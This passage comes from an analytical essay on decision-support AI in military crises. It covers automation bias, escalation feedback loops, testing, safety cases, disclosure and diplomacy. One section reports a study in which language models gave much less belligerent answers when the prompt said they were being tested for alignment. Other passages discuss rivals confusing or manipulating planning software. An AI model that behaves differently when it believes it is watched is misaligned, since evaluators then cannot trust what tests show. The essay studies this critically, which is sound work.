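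Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this kind of deference in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some versions with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most. The answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described.

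This suggests that a short training course could make matters worse by moving officers from healthy suspicion to trusting the tool too easily. But the participants were members of the public, and wrong answers had no consequences for them. They also faced no opponent who could react, so the experiment measured only one part of the feedback loop.

The professionals in Whyte's simulations and in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey did not show the same readiness to trust AI, and such wariness would slow the feedback loop. But neither study followed people through months of work with a tool that had usually been right, when people are most likely to stop checking its output.

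An independent human check caught a false alarm six weeks before Able Archer. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system that was about a year old reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, dismissed the alarm as false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement. Miles takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not really expect an attack. It may also show that they did not yet trust the satellites. That explanation is more worrying, because people who have worked with a system for ten years may be slower to overrule it. But the same distrust might also have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack.

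A staff without software can also get stuck on its first judgement. The Advisory Board criticised American analysts for explaining away facts that contradicted their view that the war scare was propaganda. When they had no information about a Soviet unit's readiness, they assumed it had not changed. The inner loop can therefore occur without AI, and it would exist on each side if both had tools. When only one side has a tool, the other side's staff will at least make their own mistakes instead of copying the software's.

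### When a loop calms a crisis

The same process can work in reverse. If headquarters lowers its alert, the neighbour may lower its own, which reduces the tool's estimate that the neighbour is planning an attack. Suppose the tool treats each stand-down as a third as likely if the neighbour is planning an attack as if it is not. Four stand-downs would lower the mistaken estimate from 81% to 59%, 32%, 14% and then 5%.

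The tool's low estimates can be as wrong as its earlier high ones. If the neighbour stands down four times only because headquarters did, a tool that starts with a 5% chance of attack and counts each step as fresh evidence will end up below 0.1%. An enemy secretly preparing an attack could encourage this error by copying every conciliatory step. The safest way to correct the estimate is to use information that neither side's alerts have produced.

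In 1983 the Warsaw Pact had sources that could distinguish an exercise from an attack much better than a count of blood drives or lit windows could. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. According to a Soviet general whom Miles cites, Soviet listeners also monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to release weapons. A side with decision-support AI but no such sources would have only the count to go on, and might be easier to frighten than a side with a good spy and no software.

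Time can also calm a government, but only slowly. Suppose a government mistakenly estimates an 81% chance that its enemy is planning an attack, and believes that an enemy with such a plan would have a 10% chance of attacking in any given month. After two years without an attack, its estimate should have fallen to about 25%. After one week, it would have fallen by less than a percentage point. Soviet fears had years to fade, but a crisis in the strait would probably end before the estimate fell much.

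Soviet fears subsided from late 1984. In January 1985, a senior KGB officer answered a question about VRYAN with a swear word. The Advisory Board thinks the most important reason for the change was probably that the expected attack never came. The huge search for evidence had also apparently found no firm sign of American preparations. Other changes helped, including the departure of the two military leaders who seemed most suspicious of the United States.

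The organisation did not shrink as the fear of an attack faded. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division for VRYAN, with 300 posts. Schaefer and colleagues show that its monthly reports continued until at least April 1989. A September 1987 report covered the elimination of a whole class of nuclear missiles, but its title still referred to signs of a sudden nuclear attack. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, later said that the reports amounted to regular statements that no country was about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

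An opponent can also break a feedback loop by reassuring the side that fears an attack. A week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that "we ought to tell them no one here has any intention" of making one. He did not mention the exercise, so the entry does not show that the Soviet alert prompted the thought. British intelligence had Gordievsky's reports, and Margaret Thatcher used the war scare to try to influence Reagan's view of the Soviet Union, according to Fischer.

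For reassurance to work in this way, the frightened side must show its fear and the other side must recognise it. A planning tool could help with either step, for instance by listing fear of an attack as one explanation for ships on alert. It could also prevent the other side from recognising the fear by treating every alert as a threat. If only one side has the tool, that side's interpretation of the alert largely determines whether the loop worsens or calms the crisis, because the other side has already acted and is waiting for a response.

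## Measures that could reduce the danger

If one headquarters' interpretation of an alert can decide the course of a crisis, precautions are easiest to take inside that headquarters, because it needs nobody else's consent. The side without the AI has fewer options, and the remaining measures require an agreement between governments that may be close to war. Governments have tried several of these measures with older technology, but hardly any with decision-support AI.

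### A second reading of the enemy

A headquarters can require at least two explanations of every important enemy move before it acts. Panda and Reddie suggest using language models in wargames as "red team assistants", which help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. A planning staff could use a language model the same way, for instance to argue that the neighbour's ships are on alert because their captains are afraid.

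The tool could also show the commander a break-even point next to its ranking. In the strait, escorts outrank patrol aircraft only if the chance that the neighbour fires on them is below about 4%. The commander would then know which guess the advice depends on and could ask an intelligence officer about it.

A second assessment from the same model may repeat the mistakes of the first. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. To detect the bias, military staff need to compare the model's output with something outside the model, such as human players' decisions, historical crises or a mathematical solution to a simpler game.

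A policy brief from CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a stricter rule that would limit AI to narrow questions and leave people to interpret an adversary's intent. Taken literally, this would rule out the opponent model, which is the main reason to buy a simulation-based tool. It also wouldn't prevent every misjudgment, since people misread China's intentions in 1950 without any software. As a compromise, officers could write down the opponent's aims and limits and let the software calculate the consequences. That fits Wolfe's conclusion from the Svalbard game that a credible simulated adversary needs transparent decision logic.

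The staff should also keep a log of its own side's alerts, exercises and secret operations, so that the tool can mark which enemy actions may be responses to them. Even an incomplete log would help, since a tool that identifies most responses prevents most false alarms. Compiling the log is harder than programming the software, because the commands that run secret operations would have to report them to the planners.

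### Testing before use

A test can mislead if the model answers differently when it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a leader deciding whether to start a war to change another government's policy. Each scenario set the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost to high or low. On average, the models rated their willingness to order the war at 20.7 out of 100. When the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3. Every model's rating fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

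The added sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. There was only weak evidence that civilian harm counted for more. A headquarters that tested its tool this way would misjudge both how belligerent the advice was and what would change it.

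The sentence may have worked partly as an instruction to consider human values, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of being tested. Chupilkin recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones. The task was also very simple. It included no military detail and required only a single number as the answer.

Another check is to ask the same question in different ways. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) repeats its scenarios, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences, because a stable tendency should persist through these changes. It also cites an evaluation based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. A headquarters could look for this bias by swapping the two sides' names in a crisis scenario and seeing whether the advice changes.

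Rare errors take many tests to find. If a tool recommends something reckless in one crisis out of 200, a hundred tests have a 61% chance of missing it. A staff would need about 600 tests to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, and the test crises would have to resemble real ones. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark of 50 template-based scenarios for software that proposes military plans. So far it has evaluated only simple programs that choose at random, and it might give high scores to plans that experts would reject.

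Test designers also have to decide how much of a war's death and suffering to include. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models for legal and moral risks, cites a hypothesis that highly abstract computer wargames encourage escalation because they hide that death and suffering. A tool that passed only abstract tests might also have done well for the wrong reasons.

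### Safety cases

Someone has to decide whether the test results are good enough. In a 2026 position paper, Riedl and Matlin argue that a language-model wargame should not inform policy until it has an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An auditor should be able to follow each step and check the evidence. Safety cases are common in industries like nuclear power, where an accident could kill many people.

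The developers of the tool in the strait might claim that a commander can safely use its ranking to choose between escorts and patrol aircraft. They would need to show that the opponent model matches how real navies have behaved, that the ranking holds when the wording changes, and that officers notice errors planted in the output. They would also have to address the risk of escalation-through-adjudication described in the paper, for example by showing that the results stay much the same with a different umpire.

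Auditing outcomes is hard in the wargames for which language models are most attractive. Matlin, Mahajan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted the games by how much freedom the players and the umpire have. An auditor can recalculate the outcome of every move if the umpire follows fixed rules, but has no correct result to check against if the umpire can describe any outcome in ordinary language. The review found that recent work has shifted sharply towards games that allow more freedom.

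A safety case covers a system in a particular setting, which here includes a rival that reacts. Evidence from wargames against an opponent without an AI tool might no longer apply once that opponent acquired one. The equipped side would then have to redo part of the safety case, but it might not know that anything had changed. For language-model wargames, safety cases are still only a proposal.

### Pauses

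A headquarters can also require a waiting period before it acts on the tool's advice. In the earlier timeline for the strait, waiting for the neighbour's answer before giving any order would still leave six hours to send the escorts, so the delay would do no harm. It would be a serious disadvantage if the tool were meant to provide the "first mover advantage" that Admiral Paparo described, and commanders would want exceptions.

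A pause is most useful if it brings in new information. Merely making each step of a confrontation safer does not change the chance of peace in Sorokin and Winter's model. However, the neighbour's answer during the pause may change what headquarters wants to do.

Requiring a person to approve each action doesn't guarantee a pause. Rautenbach relays testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that checking a target from the Lavender system took as little as 20 seconds, though the account is largely unverified. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours.

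CSET also recommends safeguards that detect tampering with a tool, but these could create a new danger during a crisis. Leaders who discover that their software is compromised may wonder what else has failed, and CSET warns that this could push them towards deliberate escalation if war already looks imminent. They would have less reason to panic if their headquarters could still plan by hand.

The neighbour across the strait cannot see these internal precautions, so it cannot tell a well-tested tool with a strict waiting rule from a poorly tested one without such a rule. It will be just as tempted to strike first unless somebody convinces it that the precautions exist.

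### What the unequipped side can do

The unequipped side can make its signals harder to miss by sending them through more than one channel. Recalling the two fuel tankers was worthwhile only if it had more than a 25% chance of getting the escorts called off. If the tankers' departure alone has a 20% chance of achieving this, and a telephone call announcing it has an independent 20% chance, together they have a 36% chance, which is enough to justify the recall. But if the same software summarises both the call and the satellite images for the commander, a single error could cause the commander to miss both signals.

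The side without AI can reduce the risk that a program will misread its military movements by explaining them directly to people on the other side. It can do this through an ambassador, a neutral government or a call between commanders before any program classifies the movement. The equipped side may still suspect a trick, so the movement should also be slow to reverse. For example, a tanker movement is more convincing once the ships have sailed 500 miles than when they have just left the harbour.

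The unequipped side can gain time by protecting its forces. In the first crisis-stability example, its tipping point for striking first was 50%. If shelters and spare airfields raised the value of a war in which it is struck first from −100 to −60, the tipping point would rise to 83%. The shelters might also raise the equipped side's tipping point by making its planned first strike less effective.

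Since the Cold War, governments have used hidden submarines, shelters and mobile launchers to protect their forces from attack. These defenses work whatever the rival's software can do. They have to be in place before a crisis, because moving missiles out of their bases during one can provoke a countermove, as it did in the Long Term Strategy Group's game. A poor country may be unable to afford them.

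### Telling the rival about the tool

Disclosure could reassure the unequipped side, but its price depends on what the equipped side reveals.

| What the equipped side reveals | What the rival can learn from it | Cost to the equipped side |
|---|---|---|
| That software advises and people decide | Whether to treat a move as a person's choice | Small |
| How it tests the tool and checks the advice | How likely a blunder is | Moderate, because tests reveal weak points |
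| Which model and data it uses | What the tool is likely to recommend | Large, because the rival can try to deceive or attack it |

CSET recommends that the United States explain its practices and safeguards. In the CSIS experiment, players who knew little about Purple State's AI went further and thought that both countries would be safer if each understood the other's capabilities. Knowing about Purple's AI made other players calmer, but it also led them to discuss how to attack the system by confusing it.

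League and Dawson point out that a government may be able to predict its adversary's decisions better if it knows which AI model the adversary uses, and for which problems. If the model is on the market, the neighbour could run its own version of the crisis through it and see whether it ranks escorts first. That would help the admiral judge what the escorts meant, but it could also help him plan a deception. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that AI agents with access to sensitive data give attackers new ways to break in, and that a subtle manipulation could spread quickly through a military workflow.

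The earlier bargaining example shows how much the equipped side could lose through disclosure. A rival that learned which data the tool used could always make itself look able to fight a war with few losses. The equipped side would then demand only half the prize. That would avoid war, but it is less than the equipped side got on average without the tool. Once it realised that the data were false, it would ignore the tool and face the original risk of war again.

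Disclosure also has to be believable to the rival. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily confirm that the software they are shown is the software used in the command centre. A government planning an attack would also have reason to claim that its tool routinely recommends escorts. If such claims could be proved, silence would become alarming, because the rival would wonder why a peaceful government had offered no proof. Governments would therefore do better to agree on what they will disclose before a crisis than to decide during one.

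### "Open algorithms"

CSIS proposed a broader approach under the heading "From open skies to open algorithms". The name recalls the Open Skies Treaty, under which member states flew unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. CSIS wants norms, and eventually treaties, on attacks against the parts of a nuclear rival's command network that process data and support decisions, though it doesn't ask governments to publish code. It argues that such rules may do more for deterrence than limits on the number of weapons. Officials and outside experts from both countries would start with joint exercises and discussions, preferably before a crisis over Taiwan.

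Older agreements offer partial precedents. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each side relied on to check the other's compliance with arms control. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. No such agreement yet exists for decision-support AI.

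A ban on attacking planning software is hard to agree on when only one side has such software, because the ban would protect only that side's software and deprive the other side of what may be its best target. The unequipped side would want something in return, perhaps a promise not to strike its leaders' communications. The United States and Israel opened the 2026 war by killing Iran's supreme leader, so a promise of that kind would have ruled out part of their plan.

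A narrower ban on attacking nuclear warning and command systems would treat the two sides more equally, because both have such systems in a nuclear crisis. But the satellites those systems rely on may also supply data to the planning tool. CSIS's proposed norm might also forbid confusing Purple's software, which some of its own players wanted to do to slow the crisis down.

### Giving the rival a similar tool

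Whether sharing the tool with the other side would help depends on why the crisis is dangerous. An attacker whose software shows which road is undefended has an advantage only while the defender lacks the same forecast, so giving the defender a matching tool would remove that danger. Sharing could also prevent the shift in power that leads to preventive war, if both sides received the tool at the same time. But in one version of the example based on Schelling's work, fear led to war only if both sides were fast, so speeding up the slower side would have caused that war. And if the tool gives escalatory advice, sharing it would give another government the same advice.

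A government might not accept its rival's offer to share decision-support AI. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share milking machines. A government that received planning software from its rival would also have to wonder whether the software contained hidden faults or sent information back to the rival.

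Sharing information about a possible attack is easier than sharing the tools for planning one. Around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers watched the same missile-warning data together at a temporary centre in Colorado. The two governments agreed in June 2000 to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The temporary centre is a useful model for conflicts in which only one side uses decision-support AI, because the side with better sensors could show the other that no attack was coming without revealing how its software chose plans.

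### Diplomacy on military AI

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they affirmed the need to develop military AI prudently. The agreement was a political statement with no means of verification, and both sides gave up little by making it because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

The joint statement also doesn't cover most of what a planning tool does. A president who ordered a nuclear strike after software wrongly reported an attack would still have made the decision personally. The Biden administration went further in its 2022 nuclear policy, promising to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Extending the joint statement to cover these actions would make it more relevant to decision support, but even harder for a rival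 to check.

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that covers planning tools more directly than any other agreement. It expressly includes decision-support systems and asks governments to test them rigorously and train their users to resist automation bias. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It is not legally binding, and a country can follow all of it without telling a rival anything about its tools.

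A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the support of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither country signed the declaration at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did. The long-running UN talks in Geneva are about autonomous weapons, so they mostly don't cover software that leaves the decision to a person.

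Countries can set up crisis lines without an agreement about AI. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. A line lets the unequipped side explain an alert before the other side's software has interpreted it, and lets the equipped side get answers that its sensors cannot provide. But both sides have to use it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Paparo did speak by video with the head of China's Southern Theater Command in September 2024. A commander who has had such a conversation in peacetime at least knows whom to ask when escorts appear in the strait.
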